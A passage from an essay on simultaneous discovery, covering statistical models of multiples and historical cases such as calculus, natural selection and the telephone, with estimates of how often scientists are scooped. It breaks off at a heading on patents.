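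Merton's doublets and triplets give 3 × 51/179 = 0.85, his triplets and quadruplets give 4 × 17/51 = 1.33, and his quadruplets and quintuplets give 1.76. These values should be equal, but they rise. With only 17 quadruplets, the step from 0.85 to 1.33 could be luck, but the rest of the list makes this unlikely. If μ were 0.85, a list with 179 doublets should contain about 13 multiples with four or more discoverers, but Merton's contains 34.

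The most natural explanation is that some problems have a higher μ because they are easier or attract far more people. Suppose 95% of problems have μ = 0.7 and the other 5% have μ = 3. Chance operates exactly as Price described within each group, but the doublets come mostly from ordinary problems and the larger multiples mostly from popular ones. The ratio for the two groups together rises from 0.90 to 1.38 to 2.17, which looks much like Merton's list.

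Inevitability therefore varies between discoveries. In the example, people miss half of the ordinary ones but only 5 percent of the popular ones. An average or a single fitted μ hides that difference. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy similarly finds that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important and less common for the rest. Kroeber and Merton drew their examples from famous cases, where inevitability is most plausible.

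Historians' attention could produce the same rise. They have searched much harder for forgotten inventors of the telescope than for those of a minor laboratory valve, so famous discoveries would have more known claimants even if scientists were no more likely to duplicate them.

Simonton's list gives a different result. Its ratio is steady, at 3 × 104/449 = 0.69 and then 4 × 18/104 = 0.69. Only the quintuplets break the pattern, and there are just seven of them. The two lists share many famous cases but give different results on the same test, so it would be unwise to base a theory of scientific progress on either.

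More recent work disputes the simple formula. *Is Science Inevitable?* fits both a Poisson curve and a power law to its four collections of multiples. In a power law, n(k) falls in proportion to k^(−a), where a is a constant, which allows many more large multiples than the Poisson formula does. The paper finds that the power law describes the data, and infers that multiples are not independent of one another. This doesn't quite follow, because discoverers who know nothing of one another will also produce more large multiples than the Poisson formula predicts if the problems differ enough in difficulty or popularity. A poor Poisson fit shows that μ varies or that the discoveries are not independent, but the counts alone are not enough to determine which.

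### What publication does to the counts

Unlike Price's blindfolded people, who don't notice when somebody else has taken an apple, scientists usually notice when somebody else has made a discovery. In 1983 the Canadian sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner accounted for this with a "contagious" Poisson distribution, in which each person who makes a discovery changes the chance that someone else will make it too. Scientists make a given discovery at a rate α while it is still unknown, and at a rate α + kβ after k people have made it. If β is zero, this is the ordinary Poisson model. Brannigan and Wanner argued that β is negative, because people stop looking for a discovery when they hear that someone has made it.

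The historical record partly supports this view. According to Simonton, the average time between duplicate discoveries fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about 2 years in the twentieth, and large multiples became rarer, as one would expect if news traveled faster. Part of the drop must be an artifact, because a list compiled in the twentieth century can include few discoveries from that century that were repeated 86 years later. But the drop is so large that better communication probably explains a good part of it.

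News of a discovery can also make a second one more likely. In Simonton's example, Chester Moor Hall devised a lens free of color distortion around 1728 and kept the design secret. Newton had said that a telescope with such a lens was impossible. John Dollond, who was already working on the problem, heard about Hall's idea indirectly and patented the lens in 1758. Hall's success made Dollond's more likely because Dollond now knew that it could be done. In a case like this, β is positive, and it is doubtful whether the two inventions are independent.

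Simonton (1986), in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*, disputed the Brannigan and Wanner model. His later writing gives communication a large role but treats it as one more influence on a process still governed by chance. Fast publication shortens the gaps between duplicate discoveries and prevents further ones, whatever made the discovery likely. He also simulated six versions of the process on a computer. In some, news of successes and failures spread, and in some, certain discoveries were easier than others. All six produced the same distribution of multiples, but they differed in how many discoveries nobody made.

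Suppose, contrary to Price, that every discovery is inevitable. After the first person makes it, others may still finish independently until the news reaches them. Let x be the average number who do. The chance of exactly k discoverers is then x^(k−1) e^(−x)/(k − 1)!, with k at least 1. To match Merton's doublets and triplets, x has to be 0.57. The model then predicts about 10 quadruplets, close to the roughly 11 that Price's model predicts when μ is set to match the same doublets and triplets.

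The two models agree almost perfectly on the multiples, but Price's model leaves some 490 of the possible discoveries unmade, while the other leaves none. This undercuts Simonton's claim that inevitable discoveries should produce mostly large multiples. They would if researchers kept working without knowing of each other's results. But if publication stops others from pursuing the same discovery, which was already Merton's explanation of singletons, inevitable discoveries will produce mostly singletons and doublets.

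The ratio check doesn't support the argument either. Publication alone makes the ratio fall as k increases, from 0.85 to 0.76 in this example, whereas differences between problems make it rise. In Merton's list the second effect is evidently larger. In Simonton's list the two effects may cancel, in which case a level ratio would not show that the Poisson model is correct.

### Chance after the prerequisites

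Simonton calls the chance view "strikingly incompatible" with the view that discoveries are inevitable products of their time. The chance view may be incompatible with Kroeber's version, in which a discovery has one possible date, but it is compatible with the more modest claim that a discovery needs certain earlier results.

Suppose that nobody could make a certain discovery before 1850 because a necessary instrument didn't exist, and that from then on scientists would make it independently at an average rate of once every forty years. If we ignore publication, the number of people who make it by 1890 follows a Poisson distribution with μ = 1. There is a 37 percent chance that nobody makes it, a 37 percent chance that one person does, and so on down Price's table. The formula fits perfectly even though the discovery had a necessary prerequisite. This is because μ is the rate of discovery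 multiplied by the length of time, so it doesn't show whether the rate was zero before that time began.

The dates of multiples are a little more informative. If the chance of a discovery were constant over three centuries, two independent discoverers would fall within a year of each other less than 1 percent of the time. In Simonton's example, a fifth of the multiples did. The arrival of a prerequisite is an obvious possible explanation for this clustering. But publication would also produce it, since it prevents late duplicates and leaves only the early ones on the list. Separating these explanations again requires knowing how many singletons there are. If the chance of discovery were low and constant, and publication stopped everyone else within a few years, multiples would be very rare compared with singletons.

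Accidental discoveries also have prerequisites. Simonton lists Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays as an example of serendipity, and it did surprise Röntgen. But he needed a glass tube with nearly all the air pumped out and a high voltage across it, so luck alone could not have produced X-rays in Newton's time. By 1895, when Röntgen made the discovery, physicists had been working with suitable tubes for about twenty years. Any of them might have noticed the rays during those years, and chance had a good deal to do with who did and when.

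## Whether co-discoverers found the same thing: calculus, natural selection and the telephone

Everyone who counts multiples relies on a historian's earlier judgment that two people found the same thing. Kuhn was uneasy about that judgment for energy conservation. Other critics have gone further and argued that many multiples exist only because one broad name covers several different discoveries.

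### One name for several inventions

The American economist Jacob Schmookler argued in his 1966 book *Invention and Economic Growth* that lists like the one by Ogburn and Thomas mostly record inventions of the same type, which can have hardly a part in common. He thought such inventions tend to appear at the same time because inventors work on what they expect to sell, so a growing market draws many of them to the same kind of problem at once. If he was right, a cluster of similar inventions is better evidence of new demand than of new knowledge, and the knowledge they required may have been available for decades.

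The historian Edward Constant examined two such clusters in a 1978 article, *On the Diversity and Co-Evolution of Technological Multiples*, including the steam turbine, which several engineers developed in the late nineteenth century. Gustaf de Laval aimed jets of steam at a single small wheel, which spun at up to 30,000 revolutions a minute. Charles Parsons sent the steam through many rings of blades, so that its pressure fell a little at each one, and used the shaft to drive a dynamo. Simonton thinks the two designs differ so much that calling them a multiple is meaningless.

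Constant's other example, the Pelton water wheel, is much closer to a true duplicate. Lester Pelton and F. G. Hesse, both in California, each designed a wheel whose buckets turn a jet of water back on itself, although they came to the idea in quite different ways. The physics makes their agreement less surprising. If the jet moves at speed v and the bucket at speed u, the water strikes the bucket at a relative speed of v − u. A bucket that turns the water straight back sends it off at 2u − v relative to the ground. That is zero when u is half of v, so in the ideal case the water transfers all its energy to the wheel. Anyone who works on water jets for long enough is likely to arrive at a similar design. Steam allows more good designs, and the engineers who worked on it diverged. Exact duplicates may therefore be most common where physics allows only one good design.

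Similar doubts arise about ideas. Economists usually credit William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras with discovering in the early 1870s that the value of a good depends on the usefulness of one more unit of it. As early as 1934, John Hicks complained about classing the three men together. Jevons and Walras used equations while Menger avoided them, and Walras was mainly interested in how all the markets in an economy fit together.

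In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed that a writer shares in a discovery only if the idea is part of what that writer was mainly trying to tell colleagues. Somebody who mentions an idea once and drops it has probably not seen why it matters. Patinkin was generalizing from his 1982 book *Anticipations of the General Theory?*, which asked whether John Maynard Keynes shared the discovery in his *General Theory* of 1936 with the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and with a group of Swedish economists, the Stockholm school. Keynes had argued that a country's output adjusts until saving equals investment, so an economy can settle down with many people out of work. Patinkin concluded that Kalecki and the Swedes had mostly studied other problems, and that even where they dealt with a similar one, their treatment of it was not part of their "central messages".

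*Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* criticizes the rule using the case of another group of economists. These Germans anticipated Keynes's theories and applied them before his book came out, but rejected parts of the book after reading it. Patinkin's approach excludes them because their central message differed from Keynes's, although they are the kind of people a sociologist of discovery would want to study.

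The better approach depends on the question. A historian who wants to know who changed economics should look at central messages, but a passing remark is enough to show that an idea was within reach in 1933, as long as the resemblance isn't one that only a later reader of Keynes would notice. Simonton points out that contemporaries often saw no similarity between discoveries that later writers grouped together, after the details had blurred.

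We have to examine the famous simultaneous discoveries individually to judge how strong they are as evidence, because general arguments of this kind can't show that. For calculus, natural selection and the telephone, this means checking whether the discoverers found the same thing, whether they worked independently, when the last prerequisite arrived and how long afterwards the discoveries came.

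### Calculus

Calculus deals with two old problems, how steeply a curve rises at a point and how much area lies under it, and shows that each is the reverse of the other. Mathematicians had solved both problems for many particular curves before Newton began. In 1637 Descartes published his analytic geometry, which describes curves by equations, and Pierre de Fermat had developed much the same method independently. Bonaventura Cavalieri treated an area as a collection of lines and found that the area under y = x^n between 0 and a is a^(n+1)/(n+1), for whole numbers n up to 9. Fermat found tangents and maximum values by comparing a curve at two neighboring points. In 1656 John Wallis extended the area rule to fractional powers, partly by guessing from patterns. Isaac Barrow, who taught mathematics at Cambridge, published a geometrical proof in 1670 that finding tangents and finding areas are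 inverse operations, but he didn't turn it into a general method of calculation.

Newton thought of a curve as the path of a moving point. The quantities x and y flow with time, and he called their speeds "fluxions", which he later wrote as ẋ and ẏ. Take the curve y = x², and let a very short time o pass. Then x becomes x + ẋo and y becomes y + ẏo, so

y + ẏo = x² + 2xẋo + ẋ²o²

Subtracting y = x² and dividing by o leaves ẏ = 2xẋ + ẋ²o. Newton then dropped the last term, because o can be made as small as one likes, and obtained ẏ = 2xẋ.

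Leibniz did not use time or motion. He imagined x passing through a series of values separated by infinitely small differences, or "differentials", which he wrote as dx. For the same curve,

y + dy = x² + 2x dx + (dx)²

Since (dx)² is negligible beside dx, this gives dy = 2x dx. The slope of the curve is ẏ/ẋ for Newton and dy/dx for Leibniz, and both equal 2x.

Simonton calls the two versions of calculus "radically different" and writes that Newton's was so cumbersome that it held back abstract mathematics in England for more than a century. This is partly true. With Leibniz's symbols, a rule such as dy/dx = (dy/du) × (du/dx) looks like ordinary multiplication of fractions, which makes it easy to remember and use. But English mathematicians also kept Newton's notation out of loyalty during a bitter quarrel over priority, so his mathematics wasn't the only cause of the delay. One can translate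 either version into the other almost line by line. Newton and Leibniz found the same general method for tangents and areas, but their notations differed in ways that mattered a great deal to later mathematicians.

The number of discoverers depends on how broadly or narrowly the discovery is named. If "calculus" meant any way of finding tangents and areas, Fermat would count as a discoverer. If it meant the use of infinite series, which Newton relied on heavily, so would mathematicians in Kerala, in southern India, who had found series for the sine and the arctangent by about 1500. That was long before Descartes published his geometry, so this part of calculus, at least, did not depend on Europe's analytic geometry.

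Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of plagiarism. In 1712 a committee of the Royal Society decided in Newton's favor, but Newton was the society's president and wrote much of the report himself. The dates support Leibniz. He was using the integral sign in his manuscripts by 29 October 1675 and his notation for differences within the next few weeks. Newton wrote two letters for him in 1676, mostly about series. The second hid its statement about fluxions in an anagram and did not reach Leibniz until 1677. When Leibniz visited London in October 1676, he read an unpublished tract by Newton and copied parts of it, chiefly passages on series. By then he had his own method, and historians now generally accept that he found it independently.

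Still, the two men had read many of the same books. Both knew Descartes's geometry and built on earlier mathematicians' work on tangents and areas. Leibniz also bought Barrow's book in London in 1673, and historians disagree about how much he learned from it. Newton can't have needed that book, since he did his work several years before it appeared, and Leibniz didn't need Newton's way of expanding expressions into series. Each man had help that the other didn't need, so a list of everything Leibniz used could include things that weren't prerequisites for calculus.

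The best candidate for a common prerequisite is analytic geometry, which appeared in 1637, 28 years before Newton's work of 1665. If Wallis's results were also necessary, the gap was only nine years. Leibniz followed Newton by about ten years, and in that time several other able mathematicians, including Christiaan Huygens and James Gregory, had access to much the same material without producing the general method, though Gregory came quite close. The case is good evidence that calculus had become discoverable by the middle of the seventeenth century, but not that anyone was bound to find it in a particular decade.

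### Natural selection

Darwin and Wallace both took a crucial step after reading the same book. Thomas Malthus argued in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* of 1798 that a population tends to grow by a constant factor, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, while its food supply grows at best by a constant amount, as in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Darwin read Malthus in September 1838. Wallace had read him years before he remembered the argument in February 1858, while ill with fever in the Moluccas.

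Their reasoning from there was very similar. Animals produce far more young than can survive. Wallace calculated that one pair of birds could have nearly ten million descendants in fifteen years, yet the number of birds in a country stays roughly the same. Individuals differ, and those with useful differences survive more often. If their offspring inherit these differences, a variety can gradually diverge from its ancestors until it becomes a new species.

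Darwin thought Wallace had found the same theory, and told Lyell that if Wallace had had Darwin's 1842 sketch, "he could not have made a better short abstract". But Darwin drew heavily on the work of pigeon fanciers and other breeders, while Wallace thought domestic animals were a bad guide to wild ones. Some historians also think Wallace was writing mainly about competition between varieties, whereas Darwin emphasized competition between individuals, but others find both in Wallace's essay. The two men later disagreed about how far female preferences explain the bright colors of male birds, and Wallace came to doubt that natural selection could account for the human mind.

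Most of these disagreements are about the evidence for the theory or how far it extends. The mechanism is the same, and it is far more specific than "a machine that steam turns". Of the three cases, natural selection is the strongest candidate for a single discovery.

Darwin and Wallace worked out natural selection independently. Darwin wrote to Wallace in 1857 that he had been studying the question of species for twenty years, but he didn't reveal his answer. However, they shared much of the same background. Both had read Malthus and Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, both had collected specimens in South America and on tropical islands, and Wallace knew Darwin's book about his voyage. Very few of Malthus's many readers in Victorian Britain had also spent years comparing the animals of neighboring islands. If natural selection required that combination, few people could have discovered it,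 even though the books were widely available.

Others had the idea before Darwin and Wallace. The physician William Charles Wells suggested, in a paper he read to the Royal Society in 1813, that human populations had adapted to their climates because people who could resist the local diseases survived and multiplied. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, applied a similar principle to species in general in 1831, but he did so mainly in the appendix to a book on growing timber for the navy, and hardly any naturalists noticed. Matthew complained after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and Darwin agreed that Matthew had anticipated him.

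On Patinkin's test, neither Wells nor Matthew is a co-discoverer, because natural selection was a side issue in Wells's paper on skin color and Matthew's book on trees. But they are at least as useful as Wallace as evidence about prerequisites, because they show that somebody could state the basic idea by 1813 and apply it to species by 1831. How long the discovery took after its last prerequisite depends almost entirely on what one counts as the discovery. If Malthus supplied the last prerequisite, it took 15 years with Wells as the discoverer, 33 with Matthew and 40 with Darwin. If the discovery includes a convincing explanation of how species came to be distributed over the Earth, Darwin also needed Lyell's geology of the early 1830s and the study of his own specimens, which he brought home in 1836, so it took only about two years.

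Darwin's and Wallace's work on natural selection was read jointly at the Linnean Society, but Darwin had reached the theory twenty years before Wallace. He kept it largely to himself, and nobody else published a comparable theory in that time. If the knowledge of 1838 had made the discovery inevitable within a few years, other naturalists would have had plenty of time to make it.

In his 2013 book *Darwin Deleted*, the historian of biology Peter Bowler imagines that Darwin drowned during the voyage of the *Beagle*. He argues that biologists would still have accepted evolution in the later nineteenth century, but would have explained it in other ways. They might have thought that organisms passed on characteristics acquired during their lives, or evolved in directions determined by their own constitution. Wallace would have published his essay on natural selection, but it would have had little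 effect, and the theory would have become important only in the early twentieth century, with the help of genetics. In Bowler's view, nobody else combined Darwin's interests in Malthus, breeding and the geography of species, or had the standing and the mass of evidence to make other biologists confront the theory.

Bowler's view is the opposite of Kroeber's claim that others would have supplied the theory almost immediately, and some of the historical evidence favors Bowler. The joint reading of 1858 made so little impression that the Linnean Society's president, Thomas Bell, later remarked that the year had produced no striking discoveries. Even after the *Origin* had made evolution respectable, many biologists around 1900 still doubted that natural selection was its main cause. Matthew's book also shows that a statement of the theory could be published and go unnoticed.

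Wallace did write the essay, however, and he did so without knowing Darwin's answer. He was also a persistent and prolific author who lived until 1913. Bowler has to assume that Wallace would have failed for decades to get his best idea taken seriously, which is possible but far from obvious. Bowler's evidence is stronger on when biologists would have accepted natural selection as a serious idea than on when somebody would first have thought of it. Kroeber can't easily defend himself with that distinction, though, because he dated the discovery of Mendel's laws by their acceptance in 1900. By the same standard, a long delay in accepting natural selection would have been a delay in discovering it.

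### The telephone

A telephone has to convert the sound of a voice into an electric current and back again. Early experimenters used equipment that switched a current on and off, as a telegraph does. Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, explains that such a device can reproduce the pitch of a sound but not its loudness or timbre, so it can carry a tune but not speech. Carrying speech requires a current that rises and falls continuously with the sound wave, which Bell called an "undulatory" current.

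Neither Bell nor Gray began with the telephone in mind. Until 1872 a telegraph wire in the United States could carry only one message at a time, and companies that needed more capacity had to put up more wire. That year Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, adopted a system that sent one message from each end at once. Hounshell (1981) writes in *Two Paths to the Telephone* that anyone who could send many messages at once "could virtually name his own price". Bell read about the new system in a Boston newspaper and began to look for a better system.

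Bell and Gray both planned to give each message its own musical pitch and have the receiver separate the pitches. The Science Museum's *Bell's harmonic telegraph receiver, 1925-1958* describes a version in which each tuned reed at one end would set off the matching reed at the other. Bell started from the work of the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who had used electrically driven tuning forks to study sound. Gray started from an observation early in 1874, when he found his nephew giving himself electric shocks from a zinc bathtub and noticed that the tub hummed at the same pitch as a vibrating reed in the circuit.

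A voice is a mixture of tones, so the telephone is a fairly natural next idea once a wire can carry many tones together. Gray had the idea within weeks. He demonstrated his apparatus in May 1874, and a Western Union official predicted that telegraph operators would one day talk to each other over the wire. But a leading trade journal pointed out that a German schoolmaster, Johann Philipp Reis, had already built a "telephone" in 1861 and that nothing practical had come of it. One of Gray's own patent attorneys called Reis's machine a toy. Hounshell reports that such opinions discouraged Gray, who went back to the telegraph. On 1 January 1875 he discovered by accident that a simple transmitter could imitate vocal sounds, but he put the idea aside again because the telegraph seemed likely to make more money. He was still seeking patents on a multiple telegraph on 27 January 1876, when he applied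 for *Improvement in Electro-Harmonic Telegraphs*, eighteen days before he filed his notice about the telephone.

Bell's financial backer, Gardiner Hubbard, also wanted him to concentrate on the telegraph. But Bell taught deaf students and knew a great deal about how people produce speech, and he was more willing than Gray to pursue the telephone. The two men had similar technical resources but differed in how much they cared about transmitting a voice. In some ways Gray's resources were better, since he was an experienced electrical inventor and Bell was a clumsy amateur.

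#### Whether they invented the same device

Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy* distinguishes Bell's and Gray's methods of making a current follow a sound. Bell relied mainly on induction, in which a piece of iron vibrates near an electromagnet and the changing magnetic field produces a changing current. He built a telephone of this kind in June 1875, but it gave only muffled sounds. Gray's notice of 14 February 1876 described a design that varied the circuit's resistance. By Ohm's law the current is I = V/R, where V is the voltage and R the resistance, so a voice that changes R also changes I. In Gray's design, a needle moved up and down in a conducting liquid, and the resistance depended on the distance between the needle's tip and an electrode below it. Bell also used a liquid transmitter for his famous call to his assistant on 10 March, but in his design the resistance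 depended on how much of the needle was in the liquid.

Bell soon returned to induction, and the first commercial telephones used it. Gray never developed his liquid transmitter. Later in 1876 he applied for a patent on an induction telephone, which the Patent Office refused because Bell had already patented one. Both inventors therefore used the principle of a continuously varying current, and their receivers were largely the same in design. Their transmitters were less alike, and Bell did not market the one that most resembled Gray's.

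American courts did much to establish the idea that the telephone was a single invention. Bell wanted to defend his patent by emphasizing the undulatory current, but his lawyer preferred a broad claim to the transmission of "vocal or other sounds", and they argued bitterly. The broad claim prevailed in 1881, when a federal judge in Boston ruled that Bell had discovered "a new art". The ruling gave his company control over telephones that worked quite differently from his own. A leading British electrical journal called the broad claim "a preposterous proposition". Beauchamp observes that Bell's lawyers, to win a monopoly, had to argue for what now seems obvious, that the telephone was one invention by one man. The case is a clear example of the critics' point about broad names.

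#### Whether Bell copied Gray

Bell heard about Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874 and immediately began to work faster. So even on the most charitable account, their work was not completely independent. Bell knew that an expert was getting results with musical tones, much as John Dollond knew that somebody had made an achromatic lens.

The more serious charge is that Bell or his lawyers took the liquid transmitter from Gray's notice. Bell's patent mentions variable resistance, but a version of the application he had notarized shortly before filing does not. Zenas Wilber, the examiner who handled both men's papers, owed a large sum to one of Bell's lawyers. Ten years later, Wilber swore that Bell had paid him $100 to reveal the contents of Gray's notice. Beauchamp judges that the evidence of wrongdoing ranges from highly tenuous to fairly plausible, and leaves the matter open.

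American Heritage's *Did Alexander Graham Bell Steal the Telephone Patent?* (2026) rejects the charge. Edwin Grosvenor, a biographer of Bell, and the physicist Ralph Meyer argue that Wilber's statement contradicted his earlier testimony and that lawyers for a rival company helped him write it. They add that Bell had already used liquid transmitters in an 1875 patent for a primitive fax machine. They also argue that the liquid transmitter made no difference to his invention, because he had written down his theory of the telephone in November 1874 and built an induction device the following June. This last argument seems the strongest, because Bell already had the principle of the continuous current even if he copied the transmitter. But the two men's drawings look most alike in their liquid transmitters, and if Bell copied his, that similarity was not a coincidence.

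#### Earlier inventors and the timing

Reis's telephone of 1861 switched its current on and off. With a slight adjustment, such as a tighter membrane, it could produce a continuous current and, if handled very carefully, transmit speech. Litigants later disputed whether Reis himself ever managed this. Antonio Meucci, an Italian-born machinist, filed a notice of invention for a speaking telegraph in 1871 and said he had made one in Havana around 1850. He said an explosion on the Staten Island ferry had left him too badly injured to pursue a patent.

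Adding every such claimant to a list of independent discoverers would be rash. At the time, American patents belonged to the first inventor, not the first to file, so any company that wanted to escape Bell's monopoly had a reason to find an earlier inventor. Backers of Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, spent over three years collecting 8,000 pages of testimony, but the judge concluded that his claim was false. Scientific American remarked during the dispute that the number of claimants was "a faithful index of the value of the prize". In the history of technology, a long list of independent inventors may partly reflect how much money was at stake.

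Reis's near miss still suggests that the necessary parts existed well before 1876. The basic telephone needed a battery, an electromagnet, the discovery of induction (1831) and perhaps Ohm's law (1827). Helmholtz's book on sound (1863) helped Bell a great deal, but Gray started from an observation at a bathtub. If the last prerequisite dates from 1831, Bell and Gray came about 45 years after it and Reis about 30.

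The reward for sending many signals over one wire rose in 1872. This demand, though not a prerequisite, brought two inventors to the same problem within about two years of each other, as Schmookler would expect.

Bell and Gray filed within hours of each other on 14 February 1876, but the filing times are a poor measure of the gap between their ideas, because Bell had been holding his application back for some time and Gray was in Washington on other patent business. Bell first described the principle in writing on 23 November 1874. Gray realized about six weeks later, on 1 January 1875, that a simple device could carry a voice, but according to Hounshell he did not conceive the liquid transmitter until the end of that year. The gap was therefore six weeks to about a year, which is still short after a wait of several decades.

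### What partial overlap can show

Someone who sees multiples as evidence of prerequisites can accept most of these criticisms. Two discoveries can share a prerequisite without being identical. If both versions of the calculus need equations for curves, neither could have come before analytic geometry, however much they otherwise differ. The US Supreme Court justice Joseph Bradley took a similar view of inventions in the 1870s. He wrote that many minds usually seek the same invention and develop it in "different and independent forms".

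Differences can even strengthen the case for independent discovery. If Leibniz had used Newton's dots and language of flowing quantities, it would be much harder to believe he had worked alone. A critic who demands both exact similarity and complete independence will reject nearly every multiple, because the more alike two discoveries are, the more likely it is that one discoverer copied the other.

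A rough calculation shows how much evidence an imperfect match can provide. Suppose that two people make a discovery at random moments within a period of T years. The chance that they do so within g years of each other is

1 − (1 − g/T)²

If calculus could have been discovered independently at any time from 1637 until Leibniz published in 1684, then T is 47, and the chance of a gap of ten years or less is 38 percent. If it had been possible for 400 years before 1684, the chance would be about 5 percent. A gap that short is therefore nearly eight times as likely if calculus had only recently become possible. The calculation does not depend on whether Newton and Leibniz used the same symbols.

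That figure is too favorable, because historians are more likely to notice and celebrate a multiple when the gap is short. It also doesn't show what had changed. Analytic geometry was new in the seventeenth century, but so were scientific societies, regular correspondence between mathematicians and an intense interest in the physics of motion. Any of these could have brought two discoveries close together in time.

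The legal scholar Mark Lemley thinks that nearly all important inventions have several independent inventors. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011) lists possible causes, including new consumer demand, cheaper materials or components, the gradual nature of most invention, and the physical limits on what will work. Only some of these involve prerequisites. A cheap battery may make a portable device possible, and someone who has completed one step of a project is well placed to take the next. But sudden demand can produce simultaneous inventions from parts that have been available for years, as seems to have happened with the telephone.

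The partial overlap between Newton's and Leibniz's work suggests that somebody in the late seventeenth century would probably have found a general method for tangents and areas without them, but not that anybody would have invented an equivalent of Leibniz's notation, which made the next discoveries easier. If later work depends on the particular form of a discovery, losing one discoverer can slow a field even when another person finds the same basic result.

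| | Calculus | Natural selection | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same discovery? | Same general method, different concepts and notation | Same mechanism, some differences in scope and emphasis | Same principle, partly different devices |
| Independent? | Yes, though the two men had read many of the same books | Yes, with Malthus and Lyell in common | Partly: Bell knew of Gray's telegraph work, and the copying charge remains in dispute |
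| Last prerequisite | 1637 or 1656 | 1798 for the basic idea, the 1830s for Darwin's full case | About 1831 |
| Gap | About 10 years | 20 years between Darwin and Wallace | Hours between filings, six weeks to a year between ideas |
| What it supports | A common prerequisite, but no fixed date | A common prerequisite, with few people able to use it | A common commercial problem more than a new prerequisite |

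## How often discoveries are duplicated

A close look at calculus, natural selection and the telephone can show how well they fit the description of a multiple, but not how typical they are. Calculating a rate requires a count of all the discoveries that somebody might have duplicated, and the lists of multiples don't include one. The 148 cases that Ogburn and Thomas found would be about half of 300 discoveries, but only about one in a thousand of 150,000.

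Several researchers have since counted the duplicates in whole populations, such as every project in a field or every patent application. The shares they found range from 0.02 to 55 percent, partly because they defined "the same discovery" differently and allowed different gaps between duplicates, from months to decades.

### Asking scientists

In the spring of 1966 the American sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether another scientist had ever "anticipated" them by publishing their discovery first. *Competition in Science* (1974), his paper on the survey, reports that this had happened to 63 percent of them at least once and to 16 percent more than once.

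Those figures cover whole careers, so they depend heavily on how many projects each scientist had worked on. Hagstrom also asked about current projects, and 1.2 percent of respondents said somebody had already beaten them to the result. Clancy assumes respondents were, on average, halfway through their projects, and doubles the rate to about 2.5 percent per project.

The two sets of answers fit together only roughly. At 2.5 percent per project, a scientist needs about 39 projects to have a 63 percent chance of losing at least one. If luck alone decided who lost, about a quarter of the respondents should have lost more than once, and even more if some of them worked on riskier problems than others. In fact, 16 percent had. Perhaps they had forgotten some of their losses, or perhaps scientists who lose a race move to less competitive problems.

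The survey's main weakness is that respondents decided for themselves whether someone else's paper contained their discovery. A physicist might well say yes if someone else had published the most exciting part of the project first, even if the two papers had little else in common.

### Races to solve a protein

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used database records rather than scientists' memories to find duplicated discoveries. They studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, usually by firing X-rays at protein crystals. Journals require these biologists to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The structure stays secret until its release, typically two to six months later. A second team that deposits the same protein during those months must have solved its structure without seeing the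 first team's answer.

In one such race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University deposited the same structure a week later, although it had collected its X-ray data seven months before the Irvine team did. The bank released the Irvine structure in June and the Leiden one in August. The Leiden team wrote that the position of the two proteins in the Irvine structure was "essentially identical with ours".

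Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. These involved 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their sample, or about 5 percent. Every race has a winner, so only about half of these projects lost, or about 2.5 percent of the sample. This is very close to Hagstrom's figure, even though he used a different method and studied other fields half a century earlier.

Hill and Stein's rate is too low in some respects, because they left out near-ties, including pairs of papers that a journal had published together, and did not count teams that lost before depositing a structure. But they treated two proteins as the same if their amino acid sequences were at least 50 percent similar, so some of the pairs were close relatives rather than exact duplicates. Duplication is also more likely in structural biology because everyone who works on a protein is looking for the same shape. Hill and Stein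 contrast this with economists who study the minimum wage, whose methods and data can differ so much that one paper rarely makes another redundant.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to be scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average guess was 27 percent, whereas Hill and Stein estimated the true chance at 3 percent. This weakens Merton's argument from scientists' anxiety about priority, because scientists in this field, at least, overestimated the risk about ninefold.

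### Shared citations and shared words

Most fields have no comparable database, so other researchers look for traces of duplication in published papers. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, looks for pairs of papers that later authors keep citing side by side in one parenthesis, because those authors are probably crediting both papers with the same discovery. His program found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* explains that users of the data can choose a stricter standard, for example by keeping only pairs with very similar wording or pairs that a journal printed back to back.

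Bikard found 10,927 pairs of papers reporting the same discovery among the 29.3 million papers in PubMed, or one pair for every 2,700 papers. The true rate must be higher, because his program could detect a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and the full text was available for at least three papers that cited both. Clancy thinks the rate would still be well below 3 percent as long as at least one paper in a hundred met these conditions, but doesn't know how many did. His figure is also slightly too low, since one paper in a hundred is 293,000 papers, and 10,927 is 3.7 percent of that. Bikard's method also misses every case in which the second discoverer received no credit, so it is better for finding examples than for estimating a rate.

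Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, searched 6,456 papers by people interested in evolutionary medicine, which applies the theory of evolution to health and disease. They looked for technical terms that first appeared in the collection between 2007 and 2011. By Clancy's account, 3,488 new terms appeared again in a later year, and 197 of these (5.6 percent) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, although some of these papers had the same authors. Clancy guesses that the true rate of independent discovery is 2 or 3 percent.

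Even that may be generous. Painter and colleagues examined five terms closely and concluded that 19 of the 22 papers that introduced them were independent. One of the terms was "triglyceride", a type of fat. The papers that brought it into the collection in 2009 included one about rat lungs and another about metabolic disease in Samoa. Several researchers found the same concept useful at the same time, but they didn't make the same discovery in any ordinary sense.

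### Patents

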